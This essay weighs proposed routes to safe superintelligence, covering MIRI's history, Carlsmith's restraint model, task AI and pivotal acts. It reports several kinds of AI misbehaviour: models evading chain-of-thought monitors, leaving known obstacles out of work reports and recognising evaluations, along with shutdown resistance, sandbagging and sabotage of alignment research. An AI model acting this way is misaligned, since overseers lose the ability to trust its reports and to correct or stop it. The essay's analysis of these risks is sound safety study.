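# Choosing a safer route to advanced AI when time and money are limited

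## What are the routes to safe advanced AI, and what separates them?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, from writing software to planning experiments. A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Several companies are racing to build both. Other people have proposed slower or less direct routes to the same goal that they hope would be less likely to end in disaster. The proposals differ mainly in who does the safety research: ordinary scientists, AI systems, people with enhanced intelligence, or computer emulations of human brains.

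All of these researchers would be working on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Most of the difficulty comes from that difference in capability. Developers correct today's systems by watching what they do, marking bad behaviour and training against it. This works as long as developers can recognise bad behaviour and the system acts the same way in tests as it does outside them. It also helps that people can still switch the system off. Greater capability weakens all of these safeguards. Reviewers struggle to grade work that is beyond them, and a system that can tell a test from real use can pass the test and still be unsafe in use. A shutdown would also get in the way of almost any goal a system might have, so a more capable system may resist it.

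Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew the worst case as a fault tree, a kind of diagram that engineers use for nuclear plants. People build a "seed AI" that can improve itself, its successors grow into a superintelligence with enough of an advantage to dominate the world, and the superintelligence uses that advantage to cause a catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold: superintelligence by self-improvement must be possible, somebody must build the seed AI, containment must fail, human attempts to make its goals safe must fail, the AI must not arrive at safe goals by itself, and nothing must deter it. Preventing any one of these would therefore prevent the catastrophe, but Barrett and Baum put no probabilities on the conditions, so the tree doesn't show how likely the catastrophe is.

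There is some evidence from current systems that correction gets harder, but it is limited. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes the main findings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for two models that the company released in November. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought (the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers). Both new models were also more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. However, they scored about as well as the predecessor on most alignment evaluations, and monitors that saw both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular sabotage and escape attempts. Mowshowitz considers the similar scores a setback, because he expects evaluations to become more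 misleading over time. He may be right, but a comparison within one company's product line isn't enough to establish that.

### The default in 2026

On the default route, which the companies are already following, they train large neural networks and make each generation larger or train it for longer. These networks are programs whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training adjusts, not from rules that an engineer writes, and no one can read a network's goals directly from those numbers. The companies then use their best networks to help build the next ones. If AI ever designs its own successors without people, that is called recursive self-improvement. *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to automate AI research, and *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) points out that the same companies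 warn of the dangers.

The best outside measurement of how much AI is speeding up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks reviewing confidential data and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* adds that METR credited AI with perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, the rate without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old one. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It also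 found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training by itself, so people still run the process.

These numbers deserve some caution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR warned that much of that evidence had several plausible readings. A rougher estimate points the same way. Thomas Kwa (2026), who works at METR, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. That is a big assumption, and some of his colleagues disagree with him. Anthropic has told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration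 due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model the company has released to the public that meets its "High" threshold for helping to improve AI.

### Four alternatives

In his 2025 essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes a "humans-only" path, an "alignment MVP" path and an "enhanced human labor" path. He includes two very different technologies in the last path, so counting them separately gives four routes.

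On the humans-only route, ordinary researchers work out how to build safe superintelligence with little or no help from AI or enhanced minds. They may well build intermediate AI systems, but people do all the core safety research, so nobody has to rely on a mind they don't yet trust. However, Carlsmith describes human researchers as slow, scarce and, compared with advanced AIs, dumb.

On the AI-assisted route, AI systems do most of the alignment research before anyone builds superintelligence. The milestone is an alignment MVP (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Carlsmith takes the term from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. People may still check an MVP's work, and Carlsmith uses "hand-off" only for the later point at which they no longer play a meaningful part.

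Carlsmith argues that this route is open whenever the humans-only route is. A safe superintelligence would itself qualify as an alignment MVP, so an MVP can't be harder to build than a safe superintelligence. This route might also be open when the humans-only route isn't, because people might be able to build an MVP unaided but nothing beyond it. The argument seems correct, but it only shows what is possible. A team that wrongly believes it has an MVP will be taking safety advice from a system that it shouldn't trust, and Carlsmith thinks much of the resistance to the idea comes from this risk. Building an MVP first would also help little if it were nearly as hard as aligning a superintelligence. Carlsmith doubts that it is, since he expects superintelligence to bring problems of its own.

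On the enhanced-human route, people with biologically raised intelligence solve alignment before anyone builds superintelligence. They would start with human motives, which nobody would have to engineer, but they would think at the speed of biological brains and no one could copy them. Barrett and Baum suggest that enhancement might instead help people keep up with AI, so that no AI gains a decisive advantage. They also warn that the technology may arrive too late, and that enhanced people might build an unsafe superintelligence themselves.

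The emulation route depends on whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular person's brain that is detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Developers would create emulated people before superintelligence, then either have them do the alignment research or improve them into a superintelligence. Carlsmith counts emulation as enhanced human labor, even though it runs on computers, because a faithful emulation inherits the person's motives. If the copy is too crude to preserve them, he counts it as AI. Operators could run emulated people very fast and make many copies of them, as with AI but not with biologically enhanced people. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing alignment nonprofit, favour a similar route. Their 2024 strategy was to halt frontier AI worldwide, enhance human intelligence (for example by uploading, another word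 for emulation), and leave alignment to the smarter people who result.

### Three security factors

Carlsmith also offers a simple model of what any of these routes has to achieve. Each AI developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful systems it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range, the most powerful systems it could build or deploy safely. Write $C_i$ for the frontier of developer $i$ and $S_i$ for the top of its safety range. Avoiding loss of control then means keeping

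$$C_i \le S_i$$

for every developer, all the time. Three "security factors" bear on this. Safety progress raises $S_i$. Risk evaluation estimates where $C_i$ and $S_i$ are, and where the next model will land. Capability restraint, which means deliberately not building, or delaying, AI systems that developers could build, holds $C_i$ down.

Carlsmith compares developing advanced AI to exploring a dark cave whose walls carry patches of toxic slime. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly (safety progress) and a weak flashlight to find it with (risk evaluation), and they need the self-control not to step forward until the way is clear (restraint). The model shows how these factors depend on each other, although real capability doesn't run along a single line, as Carlsmith says, and risk doesn't jump from nothing to certainty at a boundary. Restraint, for instance, is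 not much use to a developer that can't tell when to apply it, and risk evaluation is currently weak. In a review published in May, METR (2026) judged that the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little information about the overall level of risk.

Every route relies on restraint. Suppose a route needs $R$ years to produce a safe superintelligence, and developers left to themselves would leave the safety range in $D$ years. Whenever $R$ is larger than $D$, the route requires $R - D$ years of restraint. For example, if a route needs 20 years and developers would leave the safety range in 8 (both numbers are invented), it requires 12 years of restraint. If AI progress were 1.9 times as fast but the safe route gained nothing from it, the 8 years would shrink to about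 4, and the restraint required would grow to nearly 16 years.

The humans-only and enhanced-human routes have a large $R$, and so does emulation unless AI can speed up the neuroscience. These routes can do without restraint only if alignment is easy or dangerous AI is a long way off, and Carlsmith is unwilling to count on either. The AI-assisted route has a smaller $R$ because the research can proceed at machine speed. It still isn't zero, and Carlsmith thinks that rushing through a large amount of automated alignment research while AI capabilities are exploding would be extremely dangerous. The choice of route therefore depends largely on how much restraint is available. With a lot of restraint, he would go as far as possible with the workers he is surest he can trust, who would probably be human for a while. With only a little, he thinks much depends on whether AI can do the research safely.

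Restraint is also the fallback if no route works. Carlsmith counts two outcomes as acceptable. In "victory", people avoid losing control and get the main benefits of superintelligence. In "costly non-failure", they keep control but give up some of those benefits. Never building superintelligence would be a costly non-failure.

### Five tests

The routes differ in how many years and how much money they need. They also differ in whether anyone can trust the minds they produce, whether the work also speeds up dangerous AI, and whether the route can survive competition from developers who don't follow it.

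More money can shorten some routes, since a laboratory can hire more people or rent more computers, but it can't make an enhanced child grow up faster. A route's total cost matters less than what the next dollar would change. CNA puts the industry's spending on computing infrastructure in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so a small donor or even a small government will hardly alter the pace of the default route. The same money can achieve much more in a neglected field. *Existential Risks* (2002), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argued that a million dollars would have made a vast difference to research on existential risks at the time, but very little difference to world peace.

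Enhanced and emulated people seem to have their clearest advantage over AI in how far they can be trusted. A research director usually has good reason to believe that a human colleague is honestly trying, and less reason to believe this of an AI. But Carlsmith doubts that human motives are enough. He argues that people can live with one another's motives largely because society limits what any individual can do, and he sees little evidence in history that humans routinely turn down power when they could seize it. A person who could think a thousand times faster than everyone else would no longer be under those limits. Humans are also unlikely to willingly let others shut them down or rewrite them.

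The question about speeding up dangerous AI comes from an older idea, differential technological development, which Bostrom introduced in the same 2002 paper. He argued that someone will probably break a ban on a technology with large commercial potential, and that for some technologies a single violation could be fatal. But people can influence how fast different technologies arrive and, to some extent, in what order, so he argued that they should try to slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. For example, vaccines should come before biological weapons. The EA Forum's reference entry, *Differential progress*, explains that he offered this as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) later added substitutes, such as low-emission energy,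 to the technologies worth speeding up. Emulation would be a substitute in this sense, since it could take the place of a superintelligence that engineers design from scratch.

The principle is hard to apply because it requires knowing in advance which technologies are protective, and Sandbrink and colleagues find that this is possible only some of the time. Bostrom's own list illustrates the difficulty. In 2002 he included superintelligence and intelligence augmentation among the technologies especially worth promoting. He argued that superintelligence would help against other dangers and that its own risks would have to be faced eventually. He allowed that the order might change if it mattered to reach superintelligence through uploading rather than AI.

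Much of the relevant work also improves safety and speeds up AI development at the same time. An AI that can do alignment research can probably do much ordinary AI research too. Even measuring the danger can add to it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in METR's assessment partly by arguing that the details could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

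His worry was about rivals, which are the subject of the test of competition. The condition $C_i \le S_i$ has to hold for every developer, including the least careful. A careful developer can slow down on its own only while its lead time over its nearest rival lasts. The AI-assisted route is best suited to these conditions, because a company can follow it using the same systems that it builds to compete, and may lose only months. The enhanced-human and emulation routes require every serious rival to wait until the new minds are ready. In 2026 several leading companies backed a voluntary slowdown, but The Indian Express notes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump did not.

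## Could ordinary researchers build safe AI with little help?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent about two decades on the humans-only route before its leaders lost hope of finishing in time. According to MIRI (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to the "Friendly AI" problem, its early name for alignment.

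By 2013 he wanted MIRI to attack the problem directly. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), the transcript of a meeting with three sceptics, he says that civilisation isn't handling the problem and gives MIRI's mission as "just go do it". He accepted that somebody else might build the AI, but said they would have to design it for safety from the start. He had never had much hope of making a careless project's AI safe by bringing it results at the last moment.

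People who were around at the time still disagree about how literally MIRI meant this. Wei Dai, who has argued against MIRI's strategy since 2004, says in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) that it planned to build a "world-altering Friendly AI". He first wrote that MIRI wanted an AI that would take over the world, but changed the wording after others objected. One commenter, who has spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, remembers a milder plan to do technical research, build up a field, and improve the judgement of the people who would make the big decisions. Another recalls that MIRI first aimed for an AI that would pursue humanity's long-term good using its own judgement, then deliberately switched in about 2016 to a limited AI that would do science and engineering and stabilise the world while people worked on the full problem.

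MIRI's publications fit the second account. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported that senior staff now thought AGI was likely to arrive sooner than they had believed. That December, a MIRI fundraising appeal (2017) argued for a "minimal aligned AGI", with no more ability than it needed to end the period of greatest danger. The appeal raised about $2.5 million, and MIRI hoped to hire around ten more research staff over two years. Its director, Nate Soares, was most excited about a project to find a new basis for AI that people could align. The project avoided gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's numbers during training. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that this project had "largely failed", and he wasn't certain why.

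In 2023 MIRI made an international halt its main goal. It had become even less hopeful about a technical solution, and the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than it expected. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes stopping frontier development "for a very long time". MIRI thought this effort was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of. Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed with the shift, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best and that it should do more of the kind that supports regulation.

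This history covers only a small effort. MIRI's whole budget in 2017 was about $1.9 million, and a commenter on MIRI's 2024 update guesses that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried to form original lines of attack on alignment, many of them with similar backgrounds and assumptions. Their failure is decent evidence against a small, gifted team finding a shortcut, but much weaker evidence about what a thousand researchers with different ideas could do in thirty years.

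### Could the field recognise a solution?

Yudkowsky has written that he no longer expects this civilisation to solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work, and that people would have to enhance human intelligence first. His reason is that neither society at large nor academia can tell real alignment work from bogus work.

If he's right, extra researchers help much less than they would in an ordinary science. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of proposed solutions are real, that reviewers accept real ones with probability $a$, and that they accept false ones with probability $b$. The share of accepted solutions that are real is then

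$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}.$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 proposed solution in 100 works, and that reviewers accept every one that works but also 10% of those that don't. Only about 9% of accepted solutions would work. Doubling the number of researchers would double both the working and the failed solutions, so the share would stay at 9%. Cutting the reviewers' error rate from 10% to 1% would raise that share to about half. The money would therefore do the most good if spent on better ways of checking ideas, assuming that anyone knows how to find them.

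The weak point is the assumption that reviewers won't improve. Scientists do get better at spotting their field's mistakes, often over the sort of period Yudkowsky has in mind. The commenter who counted 10 to 20 researchers gives the example of late nineteenth-century physicists, who were so attached to the idea of absolute rest that they spent decades looking for the ether. Their successors stopped looking, and no one had to make physicists cleverer first. This commenter thinks people might solve alignment within 10 years. But physicists could repeat experiments and survive wrong answers, which researchers may not be able to do with a superintelligence.

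Soares's pessimism differs in kind from Yudkowsky's. He has called alignment a normal problem of mastering a scientific field, and doubts that it is very different from problems humanity has already solved. He is pessimistic because almost nobody works on the hard parts, and because people probably have to master the subject before they spend much time working with AGI. More years and more people would help a lot with such a problem, if the people worked on the hard parts.

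Dai also argued that if society can't tell good alignment work from bad, policymakers can't tell that Yudkowsky is right either, so it's risky to rest the case for a halt on alignment being extremely hard. A few years of apparent progress, real or not, could discredit everyone who had argued that way. MIRI's side replied that policymakers can at least see that the problem is unsolved and that experts don't agree on how to solve it. That seems right and is enough to justify caution, but it doesn't establish the figure of 30 to 50 years.

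### Two thresholds

In *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* (2011), Dai gives his own reason to doubt the humans-only route. There must be some level of intelligence below which people have a negligible chance of building a safe superintelligence, and humans seem at best barely intelligent enough to build an unsafe one. It would be surprising if both tasks required the same level, so humans are probably not intelligent enough to build a safe one.

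Write $U$ for the intelligence that people need to build an unsafe superintelligence, $F$ for what they need to build a safe one, and $H$ for the intelligence of the best human researchers. A safe superintelligence has to be capable and also have safe goals, so $F$ can't be lower than $U$. If $H$ is only slightly above $U$, even a modest gap between the tasks gives

$$U \le H < F.$$

Dai assumes that the risk of accidentally building an unsafe AI first rises with the builders' intelligence and then falls, because the least intelligent builders can't build an AI at all and the most intelligent avoid the mistake. A well-funded team between $U$ and $F$ would be near the peak of this risk.

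This argument depends mostly on the premise that $H$ is only slightly above $U$, which is shaky. As one commenter put it, humans look barely smart enough for many things when those things are just becoming possible. AI progress since 2011 doesn't settle the matter. Companies have built very capable neural networks without being able to read their goals, so capability seems to need less understanding than alignment does. This supports Dai's view that the tasks differ. But it also suggests that $U$ is low, so humans might be well above it, with plenty of room for $F$ between $U$ and $H$.

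Another commenter objected that people build things with knowledge as well as intelligence, and knowledge accumulates. The same species invented windmills and space shuttles. Dai answered that windmills need only mechanical intuition and trial and error, whereas nobody below a certain IQ can understand the mathematics behind a space shuttle. The commenter thought that less able people could still do the science, only much more slowly, if their civilisation lasted long enough. The disagreement narrowed when Dai said he had in mind a horizon of at most 100 years, because he expected enhanced or emulated people by then, and the commenter agreed that safe AI would take longer to develop than unsafe AI. With a time limit, the threshold argument becomes the familiar problem that the safe route takes longer than the dangerous one, and restraint could in principle make up the difference.

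If building safe AI requires a threshold of ability, the evidence should look different than if researchers are only short of time. If they lack time, some proposals should survive criticism, later work should build on them, and a larger field should make faster progress. If they lack ability, the field could grow tenfold and the same few objections could still defeat every proposal, though perhaps a handful of people could follow the best partial results. Comparing researchers of different ability on the same hard problems would also help, although talent and training are difficult to separate. Nobody has run anything like this test. MIRI's own attempt was too small to count, and MIRI wouldn't accept the wider field's growth as a test because it thinks most of that field's work doesn't address the central difficulties.

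In 2025 Dai added that MIRI's plan had been a bad one even if alignment is technically easy. It depended on novel philosophy about what is good. A small team couldn't be confident of finding every hidden problem, so it would either never launch its AI or launch it recklessly. If the team had succeeded, a small group would have gained world-altering power, which most people would have refused to allow if asked. Dai also thinks the plan encouraged others, including the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher arguing partly as devil's advocate, replied that any project to build superintelligence would share most of these faults, including a large international one. He also doubted that the people behind DeepMind had ever expected MIRI to succeed. Byrnes is right that a bad plan can still be better than the alternatives, but the faults Dai lists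 come mostly from projects being small and hurried. More time and a larger, more open field would reduce several of them.

### A less ambitious machine

Researchers could also make the problem easier by asking less of the AI. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment theory, describes a "task AI" that carries out a series of human orders, each of limited scope. Arbital contrasts it with a "Sovereign", an AI that pursues long-term goals in the world on its own. A Sovereign's builders would have to give it an adequate account of everything that matters, while a task AI's builders need only specify a task such as curing cancer without killing the patients or causing other damage. Specifying even that is hard, though perhaps much less hard than what a Sovereign requires.

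A suitable task can be completed. Suppose operators want one car painted pink, and let $n$ be the number of pink cars. An AI that maximises $u(n)=n$ will always prefer another pink car. An AI that maximises $u(n)=\min(n,1)$ gains nothing from a second. However, it may still go to extremes to raise the probability of one pink car from 99% to 99.9%, for example by guarding the car or painting spares. Arbital therefore also calls for "mild optimization", meaning that the AI doesn't try too hard, and low impact, meaning that it changes little besides what the operators asked for. Both are open research problems. For example, a crude instruction to minimise impact could lead an AI to rearrange the world to achieve that.

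A task AI can also have limited powers. Designers might restrict it to answering questions, or prevent it from modelling human minds in any detail so that it would be worse at manipulating people. It can ask its operators questions before and during a task, if it notices that an order is ambiguous. However, the risk of misuse is greater, because a task AI obeys whoever gives the orders and its operators face the temptation to misuse it for as long as it runs.

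Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, questioned how much safety the queries would add. He argued that an AI that had to consult people on every medium- or long-term decision would soon be at a hopeless disadvantage against one that didn't. He suggested an AI that usually predicts what its operators would say and only occasionally asks them. In his view, it could fail catastrophically only if it predicted wrongly or if an AI that always asked would have failed too, and he thought even a mediocre predictor would know that people don't want to die. Yudkowsky answered that Christiano was assuming most of the solution. A powerful search for plans that people would approve might find one that they would approve without realizing it was fatal, so an accurate prediction of their approval wouldn't prevent everyone from dying. They never settled this, and it affects the cost of the route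 because constant consultation makes a task AI slow.

The minimality principle complements task AI. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, by MIRI's Rob Bensinger, explains that developers should build only what the task requires, because every additional capability adds difficulty and points of failure. As a rough illustration, if developers had a 99% chance of making each capability safe, and the failures were independent, they would have about a 90% chance of making all 10 of 10 capabilities safe and about a 37% chance with 100. Real failures wouldn't be independent, but adding capabilities would still tend to lower the chance of making them all safe.

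Bensinger stresses that developers who keep a system weak should still take care with the rest of its design, so that it works, or fails safely, if the AI turns out to be much more capable than they intended. According to a reply to a reader's question below his post, an AI that never looks for ways to do things its makers don't want is much safer than one that looks for them and fails only because it lacks the computing power. The second AI becomes dangerous as soon as it gets a bigger computer.

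MIRI thought that even a minimal system would require a project with tight security, trustworthy leadership and a large enough lead to spend substantial time on safety. Its developers would also have to be able to explain what all of the system's most powerful computation was doing. MIRI knew of no project that met all these conditions, and it expected that most approaches to AGI couldn't be made safe afterwards without delays of several years. Developers can't explain today's neural networks nearly that well, so researchers who accept MIRI's conditions can't just give a company's current model smaller jobs. They would have to spend years learning to understand it, or start again with another design.

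### What would the task be?

Even a perfectly obedient task AI wouldn't make the world safe if a careless rival could build a dangerous one a year later. Yudkowsky and others at MIRI therefore concluded that the first safe AI had to carry out a "pivotal act", which Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines as an event that secures a good outcome or makes one much more likely. The central problem for limited AI is then to find a pivotal act where an AI designed only for that act would be much safer to build.

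It's easy to think of safe systems that don't qualify. One of Arbital's examples is an AI that can only output proofs of theorems that people have chosen in advance. A separate program checks each proof and then discards it, so people learn only that the theorem is provable. Such an AI would have great difficulty harming anybody, but no one knows of a list of theorems that would stop the race if we learned they were provable. Another Arbital example is an AI that builds the equipment to scan fifty researchers' brains and run them 10,000 times faster than normal. The emulated researchers would do about 27 years of thinking in a day. That would change the world drastically, but the AI would first have to invent advanced nanotechnology, and an AI that can do that is already dangerous if anything is wrong with it.

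Andrew Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) quotes Yudkowsky's conclusion that "there are no pivotal weak acts". For instance, an AI that posts scientifically literate arguments on social media wouldn't prevent another laboratory from destroying the world six months later. In Carlsmith's model, any AI strong enough to perform a pivotal act would be outside the developer's safety range. If that's true, task AI doesn't avoid the hard part of alignment, although it may still reduce how much of it people have to solve.

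The claim rests mainly on nobody having thought of a counterexample. How strong an AI the act requires depends on what everyone else does. If governments were willing to inspect data centres and shut down dangerous projects, an AI that merely helped with the inspections might be enough, but if nobody will help, the AI has to do everything. The best-known suggestion was to destroy or disable all the world's advanced AI chips. *We should think about the pivotal act again*, written after the release of GPT-5, points out an obvious gap in this plan, which is that people could build new chips. To keep stopping them, the AI's operators would need something like a permanent world police force.

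Critch, who works on AI safety, thinks that even planning such an act does harm. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) he considers a company that plans to use its AI to shut down every rival by force, perhaps through hacking or tiny machines that wreck hardware. Rivals would hear of the plan from former employees and fear for their property and safety, so they would race harder and take more risks. The company would have to hire people who could tolerate hostility towards the rest of the world, and its staff might come to distrust one another. If the company did get the technology, it would face strong pressure to use it before anyone could interfere.

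Critch accepts that humanity may need a way to shut down runaway AI, but he objects to AI companies planning it. They could instead build support for regulation by showing neutral outsiders what their systems can do. Critch prefers that many institutions change the world's direction through many acts, even though this would be harder to coordinate. A commenter replied that some pivotal acts are less hostile than others, and would rather have an AI create fast emulations of the best human thinkers than have it melt chips.

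The main reply to Critch was that people favour unilateral acts because they have already given up on persuading institutions. As one commenter wrote, "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan". This was a fair point in April 2022, and a policy that no institution will adopt can't protect anyone. But it assumes that institutions are nearly impossible to persuade, and MIRI became less sure of that within about a year, when policymakers took the risk more seriously than it had expected. Critch's warning about rivalry doesn't depend on that assumption, because a secret plan to disable competitors would frighten them whether or not governments could be persuaded.

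### The case for ordinary engineering

Many people working on AI never accepted that safety has to come from one decisive act. A comment on *Pivotal acts means something specific* argues that people mostly don't make complex systems safer through heroic changes. Engineers usually build something, watch it fail in small ways, repair it, and use what they learned in the next version. If alignment can be solved this way, ordinary researchers don't need a complete theory in advance, and MIRI's failure to find one matters much less.

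Two of the sceptics at the 2013 meeting made an early version of this case. In Open Philanthropy's transcript, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, doubted that developers must build in safety from the beginning. He said that the more technical safety work people do, the later in development they can add safety features. He also argued that a system which blindly repeats whatever worked before, with no robustness to new conditions, wouldn't be much use, so some of what makes a system safe also makes it work. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, doubted that an AI would be dangerous merely because it contained statistical components whose workings nobody could inspect.

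Yudkowsky answered that testing supports only the claim that the tests cover. If someone draws 1,000 good items at random from a barrel, he would trust the next one. But a real-world trial that follows 10,000 simulated ones is not a draw from the same barrel. A superintelligence would be acting in conditions its makers could not have tested, and it might be rewriting itself, so a single bad change could permanently alter its goals. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, compared this with sending a robot to Mars, where engineers combine tests with proofs and backup hardware because they can't go and fix it. Steinhardt pointed out that the comparison is less helpful than it looks, because space is a simple environment and Mars rover designers can take advantage of that.

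The optimists can claim some success since then. Developers have built powerful general systems out of opaque networks and have corrected a great deal of bad behaviour by repeated training and testing, without the theory that MIRI thought they would need. GPT-6.2 Astra also has a similar alignment score to its less capable predecessor, which may also support the optimists' view.

But Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated, which is a mild form of Yudkowsky's barrel problem. His argument was always about systems more capable than their makers, so success with weaker ones can't refute it. Success does cast doubt on the pessimistic view that researchers can learn nothing useful about alignment by working with neural networks. It also gives them results to extrapolate from, which MIRI didn't have in 2013.

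The disagreement is now largely about whether researchers can make AI safe by repeatedly fixing its failures. This works if failures show up early, if people survive them, and if the next system is similar enough to the last for the lessons to carry over. Those who expect capability to rise in small steps, with clumsy attempts at deception long before competent ones, think these conditions will hold for quite a while. Others think repair will stop working when it matters most, because they expect a sudden jump in capability or systems that learn to hide their faults before anyone finds them.

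Even on the optimistic view, faster progress leaves less time to fix faults. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company takes 12 months to reach the next level of capability and two months to find, understand and repair a serious fault. It has time for six rounds of repair before the next level. If capability then grows 1.9 times as fast, which is METR's estimate for the recent rise in Anthropic's benchmark scores, the same step takes a little over six months and leaves time for three rounds. Hiring more people would let the company work on several faults at once, but it wouldn't necessarily shorten a round, since some faults appear only after a system has been in use for a while. The company could regain the lost rounds by slowing down. It could also have AI do much of the repair work, but then it would no longer be on the humans-only route.

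## Could AI systems do the safety research themselves?

Good alignment researchers are scarce and can only work so many hours, and the AI-assisted route is meant to remove that limit. Developers would first train an alignment MVP, an AI that matches the best human experts at alignment research, and check its work until they had good reason to rely on it. They would then run many copies at once. The copies would work out how to train and test a slightly more capable AI, which would do the same for its successor, and so on up to superintelligence. People could keep checking without slowing the work, as Carlsmith points out, if they let it run and stepped in only when they found a problem, but this is safe only if they find the problem in time.

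A thousand copies of an AI research agent working around the clock would put in as many hours as 4,200 people on a 40-hour week. They would cost about $3.7 million a week, based on *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues paid about $22 an hour for each agent, including the computing power for its experiments. The copies wouldn't necessarily achieve as much as the people, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others and copies of one AI tend to have the same ideas. When Wen and colleagues let their agents choose their own research directions, most soon settled on the same few. Agents may also behave worse in groups. In Anthropic's *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, teams produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

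### Is an MVP really the easier target?

Carlsmith argues that this route is open whenever the humans-only route is, because an MVP is no harder to build than a safe superintelligence. Carlsmith also assumes that people who could finish the work alone could finish it with an MVP's help. Both premises are close to true by definition, because an AI that gave dangerous or misleading advice wouldn't count as an MVP.

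In practice, developers also have to know that they have built an MVP. On the humans-only route, researchers would work out how to make a very capable AI safe before anybody built it, and they could use that knowledge to build an MVP. Most advocates of automation would build the MVP well before anyone had that knowledge. So even if the humans-only route is feasible, that is little evidence that their version of the AI-assisted route is safe.

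Carlsmith also makes the stronger claim that the AI-assisted route is probably faster and more likely to succeed with the same time, people and computing power. He accepts that building an AI isn't always the quickest way to do a job, and gives folding laundry as an example. Building one makes sense when the job is hard, the AI would help a lot, and building the AI is much easier than doing the job.

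How much an MVP would help depends on why alignment researchers are stuck. An AI that only equalled the best experts would add hours of thinking of roughly the same quality. If Soares is right that alignment is a normal scientific problem with too few people working on the hard parts, those hours would be extremely valuable. If Yudkowsky is right that the field can't tell real alignment work from bogus work, the extra hours might mostly produce more bogus work.

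AI developers already take this approach for granted in their ordinary research. Carlsmith says that hardly anyone imagines people building superintelligence by hand, and that most expect AI systems to take over the research at some point. But mistakes in alignment research can do more harm. A failed attempt to make an AI more capable wastes some money, while a failed attempt to make it safe could lead a company to release a dangerous system that it believes is harmless.

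### How the route could fail

Carlsmith arranges the possible failures as a tree, which first divides according to whether the developers ever get an MVP.

Even if MVPs do the safety research, there may be no amount of expert-level work that would solve alignment, even if they helped to build somewhat better researchers along the way. People would then have to give up on superintelligence or look for better minds than an MVP, such as enhanced humans. Anyone who proposes relying on enhanced humans needs a reason to think they would succeed where large numbers of expert AIs had failed.

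An MVP could also be enough in principle but arrive too late or get too few resources. The company might have only a few months before a less careful rival overtook it. It might give most of its computing power to making the next model more capable, or have too few staff to review what the MVP produced. Running more copies can't always make up for lost time, because some experiments take days regardless. Carlsmith considers these practical failures extremely serious and has no clever answer to them, so developers would have to spend the money and find the time.

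The developers might never get an MVP because their AI isn't capable enough, but Carlsmith doubts that this would remain the obstacle for long. He expects any AI that could escape human control to be capable of expert alignment research too, and such an AI would eventually need to solve alignment for its own successors. So somebody would probably have a capable enough AI for at least a while before things went wrong. This is plausible, but that period might last only a few weeks.

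The harder case is an AI that could do the research but doesn't. Alignment is a young field, so developers have few examples of excellent work to train on and few experts to give feedback. They also might not bother with the tedious work of building the tools and training needed for each particular job. An AI might even sabotage its research or hold back its best work, which would make every kind of checking harder.

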